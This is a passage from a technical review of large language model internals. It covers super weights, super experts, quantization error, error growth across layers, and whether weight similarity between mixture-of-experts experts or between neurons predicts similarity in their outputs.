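Yu and colleagues search by running one prompt through the model and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down matrices. They call this method data-free, but by the definitions used here it is dynamic. The choice of prompt seems to matter little. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

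Subramanian and colleagues also confirmed the collapse in five models, using Yu and colleagues' coordinates. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In five other models, removing the two largest down-matrix weights had no measurable effect. Size alone was a poor guide, since the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. However, Subramanian and colleagues didn't report searching the second group for activation spikes, so those models may have super weights that the ranking by size missed, or they may have none.

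*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports that a layer's singular direction, the direction that a linear approximation of the layer stretches most, predicts where token vectors suddenly become very long. This suggests that weights can reveal extreme activations if a score computed from them measures strong amplification instead of averaging over all entries.

Removing a few whole experts can also sharply reduce a model's performance. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 70.2% to 55.0%. When they removed random experts instead, accuracy was 70.4%. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts lowered the average score on five reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, although perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

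These experts produce extreme outputs on rare tokens, which build up the massive activations. Su and colleagues found the same experts on every dataset they tried, and further training after pretraining didn't change which experts they were. A mean per-token cosine gives a rare token no more weight than any other, so such an expert could score as similar to an ordinary one. Checking the largest outputs as well as the average would show the difference.

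### The same weight gap on different text

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, changes nearly every weight slightly and so tests a more ordinary kind of gap. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, compare the strength of each output coordinate with the strength of its error. If w is a row of the original weights and δ is the quantization error in that row, the signal-to-noise ratio is

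wΣwᵀ / δΣδᵀ

This ratio splits into three parts. The first, ‖w‖²/‖δ‖², depends only on the weights. The other two measure how strongly the inputs excite the directions of w and δ, respectively.

For example, let w be (1, 0) and δ be (0, 0.1), so the weight error is a tenth as long as the weights. On the input (1, 10), the correct output is 1 and the output error is also 1. On the input (10, 1), the correct output is 10 and the output error is 0.1. The ratio of squared output to squared error is therefore 1 for the first input and 10,000 for the second, even though the weight error is the same.

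The experiments show the same dependence on inputs. With 3-bit weights, the relative size of the weight error was the same for every task, but the signal-to-noise ratio varied, mostly because the error produced more noise with some tasks' inputs than with others. A 3-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B kept 55% of its above-chance performance on commonsense tasks but only 21% on reasoning tasks. Part of that difference may come from the tasks themselves, since a long calculation fails if any step goes wrong.

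The rounding method also matters. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its performance with simple rounding and 91% with SPQR, the best of four methods. SPQR's weight errors were smaller and lay more in directions where the inputs have small components. A distance between weights measures only the size of the errors.

### How gaps grow across layers

A change in an early layer passes through all later layers before it reaches the output. If each layer can stretch a difference by at most a certain factor, the product of these factors limits the total stretch. With a factor of 1.5 per layer, a difference can grow up to about 430,000-fold over 32 layers. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) shows that a plain network with L hidden layers, width N and no weight larger than B can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most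 (BN)^(L+1).

Such limits quickly become too loose to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped the weights of transformers with 145 million parameters to calculate a limit for the entire model. The version that matched an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4% had a limit of 10²⁶⁴, yet its largest activation on 393,000 tokens was only 160, far from the worst case. A model with a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy.

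In LLaMA-2-7B, a small error in one layer's output can grow or shrink as it passes through later layers, depending on its size and where it starts. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer and tracked the error through the rest of the model, always relative to the length of the token vectors. With noise of 1%, which is about as large as the error caused by removing weights, errors from early layers grew. Errors from middle and late layers shrank, and the token vectors turned back towards their original directions. With noise of 0.01%, errors from every tested layer grew.

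Jing and colleagues suggest that small errors pass through the network almost linearly and accumulate, while larger ones engage nonlinear parts, such as normalization and softmax, that pull the vectors back. They argue that the gradual transition between the two patterns rules out numerical artefacts. But rounding errors could also produce a gradual transition, because they would outweigh very small noise and matter less as the noise grew. Repeating the test at higher numerical precision would show whether rounding errors are responsible.

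Changing many layers at once introduces new error at each changed layer. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* proves that a larger error in one layer raises the minimum error in the next. The total can therefore keep growing even if later layers absorb part of each error. For models with some experts removed, *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) separates these two effects by writing the final error as a sum over layers. Each term is the error that one layer introduces, multiplied by an operator that describes how later layers change it. The paper also argues that the unmodified model's activations give a good approximation of the error each layer introduces.

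Zhou, Cao and colleagues found that larger models amplify quantization errors less from layer to layer. With one quantization method at 3 bits, Qwen3-0.6B kept 31% of its overall performance and Qwen3-14B kept 88%. Quantization also introduced smaller errors in the larger model to begin with, so weaker amplification explains only part of its advantage.

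## Measurements on the experts of language models

Mathematically, weight similarity and output similarity can agree or differ, so only measurements can show whether they agree in trained models. Lo and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, on three models that differ in size, number of experts and training method.

| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Used per token | Neurons per expert | Training |
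|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 32 | 8 | 2 | 14,336 | not disclosed |
| DeepSeekMoE | 27 | 64 | 6 | 1,408 | from scratch |
| Grok-1 | 64 | 8 | 2 | 32,768 | from scratch |

DeepSeekMoE also has two shared experts that process every token. Lo and colleagues left them out of the weight comparison because they form a single larger block. For reference, they added Mistral 7B, a dense model from the company that made Mixtral. It has one feed-forward block per layer, with the same dimensions as a Mixtral expert.

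### Weight similarity before and after reordering

Lo and colleagues flattened each expert's gate, up and down matrices and computed the cosine for every pair of experts in a layer. Most Mixtral pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.4, with lower values in layers 22 to 30. The scores were close to zero in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1. Zhao and colleagues averaged the correlation between experts' weights over whole models and got 0.2612 for Mixtral, 0.0006 for DeepSeekMoE and 0.0000 for Qwen1.5-MoE. A correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting each matrix's mean entry, so a constant added to every weight can't explain Mixtral's correlation.

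In some Mixtral layers, one expert is less similar to the others than they are to one another. This appears as a dark cross on a heat map that shows each pair's score as a colour. Lo and colleagues saw it most often for the expert they number 3. *DOCS*, which used a different measure of weight similarity, also found a single outlier in many layers and suggests that a large share of the training data went to that expert. Lo and colleagues found that the router chose their outliers less often than other experts and gave them lower scores, but they used a prompt of only about 64 tokens, which shows little about how much data an expert received during training.

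To rule out differences in neuron order, Lo and colleagues reordered the neurons in several layers to maximise the cosine, separately for each matrix. They used Kendall's τ to measure how much the order changed. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one.

In Mixtral, τ averaged 0.75 and the similarities hardly changed, so most neurons were already paired with their best match. Leaving 80% of the neurons in place and shuffling the rest would give about the same τ. τ was −0.0002 in DeepSeekMoE and −0.0003 in Grok-1, and their similarities rose substantially, but only to around 0.01.

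Matching raises the cosine of even unrelated matrices, to about 0.07 for DeepSeekMoE's dimensions and about 0.05 for Grok-1's, so this rise is not a sign of hidden similarity. The reordered scores are what chance would produce if "around 0.01" is an order of magnitude. If the figure is literal, the scores are lower than an optimal matching should find even between random matrices, and the calculation probably has a fault. Joint matching would have given even lower scores.

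*SlimMoE* (2025) found a similar contrast between Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE. For each neuron in one randomly chosen expert, it identified the most similar neuron in a second expert. In Mixtral, the best match tended to be at the same position, and the similarities were much higher than in Phi-3.5-MoE, where the positions did not correspond.

### Outputs with every expert switched on

To compare outputs, Lo and colleagues ran each text through a model twice. In the first pass, the router worked normally, and they saved the token vectors each layer output. In the second pass, they fed each layer the saved vectors from the layer before it, switched on all of its experts and recorded each expert's output. This kept the extra experts from changing the inputs to later layers.

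They used a short input, the first few words of a sentence, and a long one, ten passages from the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103 with about 1,100 tokens in total. They then repeated the long-input test on 266,000 tokens of WikiText, 84,000 tokens of school mathematics problems and 188,000 tokens of code. The patterns for Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE stayed the same. They did not run the larger test on Grok-1 because they lacked the computing power.

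Mixtral's average output maps resembled its weight maps. Both contained dark crosses, and in both the similarity fell with depth but rose again in the last layer. DeepSeekMoE's experts gave nearly unrelated outputs, except in the last layer. Grok-1's experts gave very similar outputs for every token of the short input, even though the cosine similarities between their weights were near zero.

These results rule out the strong version of the claim, that the two scores have about the same value. Grok-1 contradicts it, and so do Mixtral's last two layers, because many output cosines there exceeded 0.8 on the short input. The weaker version, that the two scores put the pairs in the same order, would still hold in Mixtral if the resemblance between the maps is real.

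Lo and colleagues suggest that Grok-1's experts behave alike because each is large enough to learn comprehensive knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the experts share a constant output or one very large coordinate. Comparing their outputs on mismatched tokens would reveal this. Six words are also too few to show how the experts of a 314-billion-parameter model behave in general.

In Mixtral, and less often in DeepSeekMoE, the experts that the router chose for a token gave more similar outputs than the others did. Lo and colleagues think this may be because chosen experts tend to produce longer output vectors, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so length alone cannot raise it. Whatever the cause, an average over all experts and all tokens will understate how similar experts are when the model uses them together.

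Lo and colleagues report that DeepSeekMoE's average similarities approach zero for the long input, which cannot be right if they used angular similarity, as they say they did. Angular similarity is 0.5 for outputs at right angles and zero only for outputs that point in opposite directions, and the outputs of 64 experts cannot all be opposite to one another. A plane through the origin can separate at most 32 × 32, or 1,024, of their 2,016 pairs. A randomly placed plane separates two vectors with a probability equal to their angle divided by π, so the average of this probability over all pairs is at most 1,024/2,016, or 0.508. The average angular similarity is one minus this average, so it is at least 0.492 on every token.

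The values near zero were probably plain cosines. DeepSeekMoE's experts would be unrelated on either scale, but the scale matters more for Mixtral because it changes how the same heat map should be read.

### Judging agreement by eye

Lo and colleagues judged from the heat maps that weight similarity and output similarity were alike, without calculating a correlation between them. Both maps show a clear dark cross, but it involves only one expert and so only seven of the 28 pairs of experts in a Mixtral layer.

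Suppose the outlier's seven pairs score lower than the other 21 on both maps, and all other differences between pairs are noise that is uncorrelated between the maps. If the gap is four times the standard deviation of the noise, the two maps have a correlation of 0.75. Yet the weights would not help predict which of the other 21 pairs have similar outputs, so they could not help an analyst choose two ordinary experts to merge.

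The shared decline with depth has the same limitation. It shows that layers whose experts have more similar weights also have more similar outputs, which may help when deciding how many experts each layer needs. It doesn't show that ranking the expert pairs within a layer by weight similarity gives the same order as ranking them by output similarity. The DeepSeekMoE results don't resolve this either, because the scores are all close to zero and the order of the pairs may be mostly noise.

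Weight similarity and output similarity give different orders when Mixtral's experts are compared with the Mistral block. The experts' flattened weights are more similar to the Mistral block's, at about 0.6, than to one another's, but their outputs are more similar to one another's than to the Mistral block's. The outlier experts' weights are less similar to Mistral's than the other experts' weights are, yet on the short input their outputs were often more similar to Mistral's. If the Mistral block received token vectors from its own model instead of Mixtral's, the different inputs could explain why its outputs match the experts' less well overall, but would not so easily explain why the outliers' outputs match it better.

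Lo and colleagues also used a second weight score, the cosine between the average rows (or columns) of two matrices. By this score, the gate matrices of Mixtral's experts are often more similar to one another than to Mistral's, which matches the pattern in the outputs. But with two weight scores and three matrices to choose from, some map will often resemble the output map by chance.

### Router rows and gate matrices

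In one case, Lo and colleagues calculated correlations to test whether pairs of experts with similar router rows also have similar gate, up or down matrices. They compared the matrices by their average rows or columns. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one similarity that a straight-line fit predicts from the other, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Gate | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
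| Mixtral | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grok-1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

By chance alone, R² would average 1/27, or about 0.04, with 28 pairs and 0.0005 with DeepSeekMoE's 2,016 pairs. The up and down results are therefore at or near chance level in all three models, while the gate results are clearly above it.

The average for Grok-1 is misleading because it uses squared correlations, which hide the sign. Grok-1's correlations between router and gate similarity were mostly positive in the early layers but mostly negative from about layer 25 onwards, reaching −0.83 in layer 30. In many of these later layers, experts with more similar router rows tended to have less similar gate matrices. The link is most consistent in DeepSeekMoE, where the correlations lay between 0.46 and 0.78 in every layer.

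Lo and colleagues explain the link by what the rows do. A router row determines which tokens reach an expert, and a gate row determines which of those tokens activate a neuron, so both may learn similar things. A more specific reason is that the gradients for a gate row and a router row are both multiples of the token's vector. When experts receive similar tokens, training therefore tends to move both rows in similar directions.

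The same argument applies to up rows, but they show no link, possibly because of the averaging. The signs of up rows are arbitrary, so neurons that respond to the same tokens can have up rows that point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. Gate rows don't have this problem. The near-zero results therefore don't show that the up and down matrices are unrelated to routing.

Averaging can also magnify a tiny shared component. In DeepSeekMoE, the average gate rows of two experts sometimes had a cosine above 0.4, although the full matrices had cosines near zero. Suppose every gate row in both experts contains the same vector, which accounts for 0.05% of the row's squared length, and the rest is random. The flattened matrices then have a cosine of 0.0005. Averaging 1,408 rows cancels most of the random part, so the averages have a cosine of 0.41. The gate matrices can therefore contain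 a little information about routing even when the experts have almost no neurons in common.

Router rows and gate matrices are both weights, so agreement between them is not evidence that weights predict outputs. At most, it supports using weights to find experts that receive similar tokens.

### Why common ancestry produces agreement

Unlike the experts of the other two models, Mixtral's probably come from upcycling, so they started as copies of the same block. This difference could explain most of these results. According to *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), such copies diverge because the router sends them different tokens. In the paper's experiments, models that started the experts from random weights but kept the rest of the dense model took a long time to catch up.

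The companies behind DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 trained them from scratch. Lo and colleagues only conjecture that Mixtral was upcycled, but the evidence is strong. Experts that start from independent random weights would not be expected to have similar neurons in the same positions. Mixtral's experts do, and neurons in the same position often have similar gate values across experts too. Copying one random block eight times could produce the same alignment, but it wouldn't explain the cosine similarity of about 0.6 with Mistral 7B.

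The sizes of the cosines also fit. Suppose each expert's weights are the original block's weights plus a change, and the changes are perpendicular to the original weights and to one another. If two experts have cosines a₁ and a₂ with the original, their cosine with each other is a₁a₂. For Mixtral this gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is within the observed range of 0.2 to 0.4. An expert that has changed more, with a cosine of only 0.4 to the original, would have a cosine of 0.24 with the other experts. These lower values would produce a dark cross that extends to the Mistral row, as Lo and colleagues observed in the weights.

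If the changes had unrelated effects on real inputs, the same reasoning would apply to outputs. All experts would keep part of the original block's output, and an expert that had changed more would be less similar to the rest. A weight cosine can miss real similarity when neurons differ in order or sign, but experts copied from the same block have matching neurons in the same order and with the same signs. Experts trained from scratch have no original block in common, and their weight cosines would stay near zero even if they had learned some of the same neurons.

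But this explanation predicts that Mixtral's experts would be closest to the Mistral block in outputs as well as in weights, and they are closest only in weights. Perhaps the experts share a change that makes up only a small part of their weight matrices but acts on the strongest input directions. Such a change would make their outputs more similar to one another than to Mistral's without raising the cosine similarity between their weights much. An expert that mostly lacked this change would be an outlier among the experts, but its outputs would be more like Mistral's. Comparing the experts' outputs with Mistral's on the same token vectors would be a good test of this.

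How much of the original similarity remains depends on further training. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-MoE*, trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters, converted it into models with eight experts and trained those on up to 300 billion tokens. The average similarity between experts fell steadily in these upcycled models, while it stayed at zero in a model trained from scratch. Wei and colleagues don't define their similarity score, so the curves may describe weights or outputs, but they show that the starting point affects the similarity between experts long into training.

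Wei and colleagues recommend tracking expert similarity during training because the upcycled model with the most similar experts performed worst. That model also had the lowest learning rate, which they blame for its poor performance. A low learning rate keeps weights close to where they started, so the high similarity may be only a side effect of too little learning.

After shorter training, the copies can remain almost identical. *DeRS* (2025) measured the experts of MoE-LLaVA-Phi, an upcycled model that processes images and text. In its last expert layer, each expert had a cosine of 0.9997 or 0.9998 with the original block and 0.9996 with the other experts. The product rule predicts 0.9994 to 0.9996 between experts.

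Qwen1.5-MoE shows that common ancestry alone doesn't guarantee similar weights. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) lists it among the models known to be upcycled, in this case from the dense Qwen1.5-1.8B, and detects the relationship from the weights. Yet Zhao and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.0000 between its experts. Zhang and Goldstein's method usually compares word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, so the detection doesn't show how much of the dense block remains in the experts. The developers could have given each expert a different set of the block's neurons, or shuffled the neurons. If they shuffled them, careful neuron matching might still reveal the common origin.

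### How Mixtral's experts respond to small changes in their input

In *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, Liu (2026) compared experts by their Jacobians. An expert's Jacobian is a table of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. Liu averaged each expert's Jacobian over many inputs, flattened the average into a vector and computed cosines between the experts' vectors. A constant part of an expert's output does not affect the cosines, since its rate of change is zero.

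Across three layers and two datasets, the average cosines were 0.034 to 0.085 for Mixtral's experts and 0.000 to 0.001 for Qwen1.5-MoE's. Liu describes both as near zero and concludes that experts carry out distinct transformations. Mixtral's low scores seem to contradict its weight cosines of 0.2 to 0.4.

Weight cosines of this size predict such low scores. The average Jacobian is approximately a sum over neurons of each neuron's down column times its up row. If neurons in the same position are similar and all others are unrelated, the cosine between two such sums is the cosine of the down matrices times the cosine of the up matrices. Using Zhao and colleagues' average of 0.26 for both gives a prediction of 0.07, close to the average of 0.06 across Liu's six Mixtral results. The lowest results came from layer 29, in the range where Lo and colleagues also found lower weight similarity.

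This calculation ignores the input's effect on the gate and assumes that all neurons are about equally active, so the close match may be partly luck. It still suggests that the weights of an upcycled model contain useful information about how similarly its experts respond, though the two scores need not be equal. The evidence consists of averages for a few layers, so it doesn't show whether individual pairs of experts follow the rule.

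In Qwen1.5-MoE, the scores of individual pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.023. Mixtral's typical score of 0.06 is nearly three times that standard deviation, which gives a rough idea of how far it is from chance.

### An experiment that found no relationship

Kim tried to change weight similarity during training by adding a penalty for overlap between the experts' up matrices. The overlap is the mean squared cosine over all pairs of experts. Kim used seven penalty strengths, from 0 to 0.2. The 130-million-parameter model had six layers, with eight experts in each layer and two used per token. It was trained for 10,000 steps on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

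The measure of output overlap was also a mean squared cosine, but it covered only the two experts that the router selected for each token. Kim lists the results for five of the seven runs.

| Penalty strength | Weight overlap | Output overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

Over all seven runs, the correlation between weight overlap and output overlap was −0.293, with a p-value of 0.523. A correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would turn up about half the time if the two were unrelated. As further evidence that weights and outputs are independent, Kim points out that output overlap was about 1,000 times as high as weight overlap in the run without a penalty.

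The factor of 1,000 means little because the two overlaps have different chance levels. An up matrix in this model has 2,048 × 512 entries, so unrelated matrices have a mean squared cosine of about 0.000001. Output vectors have only 512 entries, so unrelated outputs average about 0.002. With random weights and outputs, the two overlaps would therefore differ by a factor of 2,048, about twice the factor that Kim found. Weight overlap was about 570 times its chance level, and output overlap was about 290 times its chance level.

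The correlation isn't informative either. Output overlap stayed between 0.564 and 0.593 in the five listed runs, a range so narrow that random differences between runs could account for it. With seven runs, a correlation must exceed 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and a true correlation of 0.5 would reach that threshold only about one time in five. Kim's 95% confidence interval is −0.857 to 0.590. The correlation for the five listed runs is −0.15, but it is 0.90 without the run with the strongest penalty.

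The penalty also increased weight overlap, which it was meant to reduce. Overlap rose with each increase in penalty strength in the table and ended five times as high as without a penalty. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with the natural course of training. A programming error could also explain the increase. In either case, the experiment cannot show what happens to outputs when training makes experts' weights less similar.

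The two scores can also cover different experts. Kim used no load-balancing term, the usual addition to training that stops the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. If the router sent most tokens to the same two or three experts, output overlap would describe only those, whereas weight overlap averages over all 28 pairs. Weight overlap also compares only the up matrices, while an expert's output depends on its gate and down matrices as well.

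Kim's results for separate layers are somewhat more informative. Weight overlap was about ten times as high in the last two layers as in the earlier ones, but the ratio of output overlap to weight overlap was about a tenth as high, so output overlap must have been roughly the same in all layers. This is evidence against a simple relationship between weight overlap and output overlap across layers, though it comes from a single small model, and Kim acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

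The main difficulty is that Kim compared training runs, whereas someone inspecting a finished model needs to compare pairs of experts within it. The relationship between weight similarity and output similarity can be completely different in the two comparisons. For example, a change in training could make the outputs of all pairs equally more similar without changing their weights much, while in every run the pairs with the most similar weights still had the most similar outputs. Kim's experiment therefore doesn't contradict what Lo and colleagues reported for Mixtral.

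### Comparing individual pairs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated weight similarity with output similarity across the pairs of experts in a language model. Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts and therefore 8,128 pairs in each layer. For each pair, they compared the cosine similarity of the weights with how often the router selects both experts for the same token. They measured this joint selection by normalized pointwise mutual information, which is 0 if the selections are independent and 1 if the experts are always selected together.

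In the five reported layers, the correlation ranged from 0.085 to 0.208 for the gate matrices and from −0.026 to 0.020 for the up and down matrices. The strongest correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation between pairs. With so many pairs, a correlation can be statistically significant but still useless for predicting which experts the router selects together.

As in the router comparison by Lo and colleagues, there is a link for gate matrices and almost none for the others, and arbitrary signs could again be part of the reason. Chakrabarti and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that experts that work together compute different things and complement each other, since their up and down matrices are nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular weights don't imply different outputs, and the reported correlations don't involve any measurement of outputs.

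Other evidence about outputs in recent models makes their conclusion plausible. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* examined merged models, including versions of Qwen3-MoE, and found that the swapped experts gave nearly unrelated outputs. Weight similarity and output similarity would then both be near zero, as in DeepSeekMoE, which again leaves open whether the two measures rank the pairs of experts in the same order.

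A direct test would compute both scores for every pair of experts in a layer and correlate them separately for each layer, so that differences in depth don't count as agreement. Ordinary significance tests would be wrong because each expert belongs to many pairs. Shuffling the expert labels in one of the two tables and recomputing the correlation many times would show how strong a correlation to expect by chance. Repeating the calculation without the most unusual expert would show whether that expert alone is responsible for the result.

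Such a test should also account for how often the model uses each expert. On WikiText-2, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that the 64 most-used of the 128 experts received 94.5% of the selections, while about 25 experts per layer each received less than one in 10,000. Over a third of all pairs include at least one of these nearly unused experts, so an unweighted correlation could depend heavily on outputs that the model almost never produces on such text. This proportion may differ on code or mathematics, for which the router selects noticeably different experts.

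## Measurements on single neurons

Two neurons are easier to compare than two experts, because each neuron has only a few thousand weights and a single activation per token. Researchers have mostly tested indirectly whether neurons with similar input weights fire on the same inputs. They merge neurons that look alike, or average two networks after matching their neurons, and check whether the resulting network still works.

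### A rule for merging two neurons

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a merging rule that needs no data. It applies to a block without gates, whose output is

z = a₁h(w₁·x) + a₂h(w₂·x) + …

Here wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, including its bias (a constant added to the neuron's input), aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and h is an activation function such as ReLU. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, the first two terms combine into (a₁ + a₂)h(w₁·x). We can then delete neuron 2 and add its outgoing weight to neuron 1's without changing the output.

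If the incoming weights differ by ε = w₂ − w₁, merging changes the output by a₂(h(w₂·x) − h(w₁·x)). Neither ReLU nor the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, ever rises faster than its input. The two activations therefore differ by at most |ε·x|, so

squared error ≤ a₂²(ε·x)² ≤ a₂²‖ε‖²‖x‖²

The factor ‖x‖² is the same for every pair of neurons, so Srinivas and Babu leave it out. They compute a₂²‖ε‖² for all pairs, merge the pair with the lowest value, and repeat. If the network has several outputs, they average a₂² over them.

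For example, let w₁ be (1, 2) and w₂ be (1, 1.9), with outgoing weights of 3 and 0.5. On the input (2, 1), the ReLU activations are 4 and 3.9 and the output is 13.95. Deleting neuron 2 and raising neuron 1's outgoing weight to 3.5 gives 14, an error of 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.11. Deleting neuron 2 without adjusting neuron 1 gives 12. Deleting neuron 1 instead and raising neuron 2's outgoing weight to 3.5 gives 13.65, an error of 0.3, so it is better to delete the neuron with the smaller outgoing weight.

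The last step of the inequality removes the need for data by ignoring Σ, the input second-moment matrix. Suppose Σ is diag(100, 1) and all outgoing weights are equal. The incoming weights of one pair of neurons differ by ε = (0.1, 0), and those of another pair by ε = (0, 0.5). The rule merges the first pair because its squared difference ‖ε‖² is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the second. But the average of (ε·x)² is 1 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

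A neuron's output depends on its bias as well as the direction of its weights. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the same weights but biases of 0 and −2, and w·x follows a standard normal distribution. The first fires on half of all inputs and the second on only 2.3%. Their activations have a correlation of 0.44, although their weights without the bias have a cosine of 1. Srinivas and Babu include the bias in their comparison, but they scale it separately because biases are often much larger than other weights.

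A similar rule holds for gated neurons. If two neurons have the same gate row and the second neuron's up row is c times the first's, we can delete the second neuron and add c times its down column to the first neuron's down column. This works for negative c too, so we can merge two neurons without error even if their up rows have a cosine of −1.

### What merging does to accuracy

Srinivas and Babu tested the rule by removing neurons from a 500-neuron layer in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The original network's accuracy was 99.06%.

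| Neurons removed | Merging rule | Removal by weight size | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.09 | 99.05 | 98.63 |
| 300 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 97.81 |
| 400 | 98.47 | 97.60 | 92.07 |
| 450 | 97.55 | 92.87 | 86.35 |
| 470 | 94.18 | 62.06 | 69.82 |

CaffeNet, a larger image classifier, could lose a smaller share of its neurons before its accuracy fell much. Removing 700 of the 4,096 neurons in one layer lowered accuracy from 57.84% to 57.68%, but removing 2,800 lowered it to 48.16%.

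These results show that the rule works, but not that it works because the weights are similar. The rule also favours neurons with small outgoing weights, and it compensates for each deletion, which the two simpler methods don't do. In a test on spam detection, the rule failed completely without this compensation. That network used sigmoid neurons, whose activations are always positive, so adding a deleted neuron's outgoing weight to another neuron's preserves part of the deleted neuron's average contribution even if the two fire on different inputs. Merging random pairs with the same compensation would show how much weight similarity contributes.

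### Grouping neurons by weights or by activations

In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) tested separately how to choose which neurons to merge and how to build their replacement. They trained ten networks on MNIST handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid neurons, and compressed them without further training.

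They chose the neurons with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a set number of clusters. They represented each neuron by its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights in one version, and by its activations on 10,000 training images in the other.

They also built the replacement neuron for each cluster in two ways. In the first, they took a weighted average of the cluster's weights. In the second, they averaged the cluster's activations on each of the 10,000 images, applied the inverse of the sigmoid to find the inputs that would produce those averages, and fitted new incoming weights to those inputs by least squares.

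The most accurate combination grouped neurons by weights and fitted the replacements to data. When few neurons remained, grouping by weights was more accurate than grouping by activations. Kuniya and Ohkubo plot these accuracies but do not list the values. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the pattern was the same but the differences were smaller, and the version that used no data also did well at moderate compression.

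Kuniya and Ohkubo suggest that activations carry only partial information about a neuron, whereas its weights combine what it has learned. They think data helps with the replacement because least squares can find a sigmoid neuron that reproduces the average response.

The outgoing weights may be a better explanation, because only the weight-based grouping included them. If all neurons in a cluster have the same outgoing weights, the cluster affects the next layer only through the sum of its activations. A replacement that reproduces the neurons' average activation is then enough, even if the original neurons fire on different inputs.

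Their test with random inputs supports this explanation. They replaced the images with random numbers from a normal distribution, which vary equally in every direction. With these inputs, neurons in the first hidden layer that have similar incoming weights and biases should have similar activations, so grouping by weights and grouping by activations should nearly agree if incoming weights were what mattered. But grouping by these activations did worse than grouping by weights. Fitting the replacement neurons to random inputs still improved accuracy. Grouping by incoming weights and biases alone would test more directly whether they can predict which neurons fire together.

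### Why separate networks need common coordinates

We can compare neurons in the same layer directly because they share an input vector. Across two separately trained image classifiers, we can compare neurons directly only in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a particular pixel. To compare neurons in a later layer, we first have to match the neurons in the layer before it.

In a transformer, we can also rotate every token vector in the same way without changing the model's predictions, as long as we rotate all the weights that read from or write to those vectors too. Li and Shen make this possible by first moving the scaling factors of the normalization steps into the matrices that follow.

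For example, a neuron with the gate row (1, 0) computes a gate value of 3 for the token vector (3, 4). Rotating both by 90 degrees gives the row (0, 1) and the token vector (−4, 3). The gate value is still 3, but the cosine between the old and new rows is 0. With 4,096 coordinates, a random rotation would leave nearly all such cosines within about 0.03 of zero, so a low cosine between neurons of separately trained transformers doesn't show whether they compute the same thing.

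Li and Shen undo the rotation using the method from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025). They collect the weights that read from or write to the token vectors in each model, and calculate the rotation that brings the two collections closest together. If both models split text in the same way, each row of the token embedding table belongs to the same token in both and so provides a fixed point of reference.

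We can compare activations without this alignment. A neuron produces one number per token, and we can correlate those numbers with the numbers from any neuron in another model, even if the models have different shapes. *Transport and Merge* (2026) uses activations to find corresponding neurons in language models with different architectures, then combines the weights of those neurons.

### Matching image networks by weights and by activations

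If a matching pairs the right neurons, averaging the weights of two networks should produce a network that still works. Researchers measure this by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss (prediction error) along the straight line between the two sets of weights, minus the average loss of the two original networks. A barrier of zero means every mixture of the two sets of weights performs at least as well as that average.

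*Git Re-Basin* compared matching by weights with matching by activations. For networks with three layers of 512 neurons trained on MNIST, both methods reached a barrier of zero, though weight matching did slightly better. The two also performed similarly on the other image tasks. Weight matching was orders of magnitude faster, taking three seconds for the MNIST networks and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a much larger image classifier.

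The barrier depended strongly on width. After weight matching, two ResNet20 networks of normal width still had a clear barrier on the CIFAR-10 image collection, but much wider versions had none. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, weight matching lowered the barrier by 67%. The paper also lists cases where matching fails, including networks early in training and some MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

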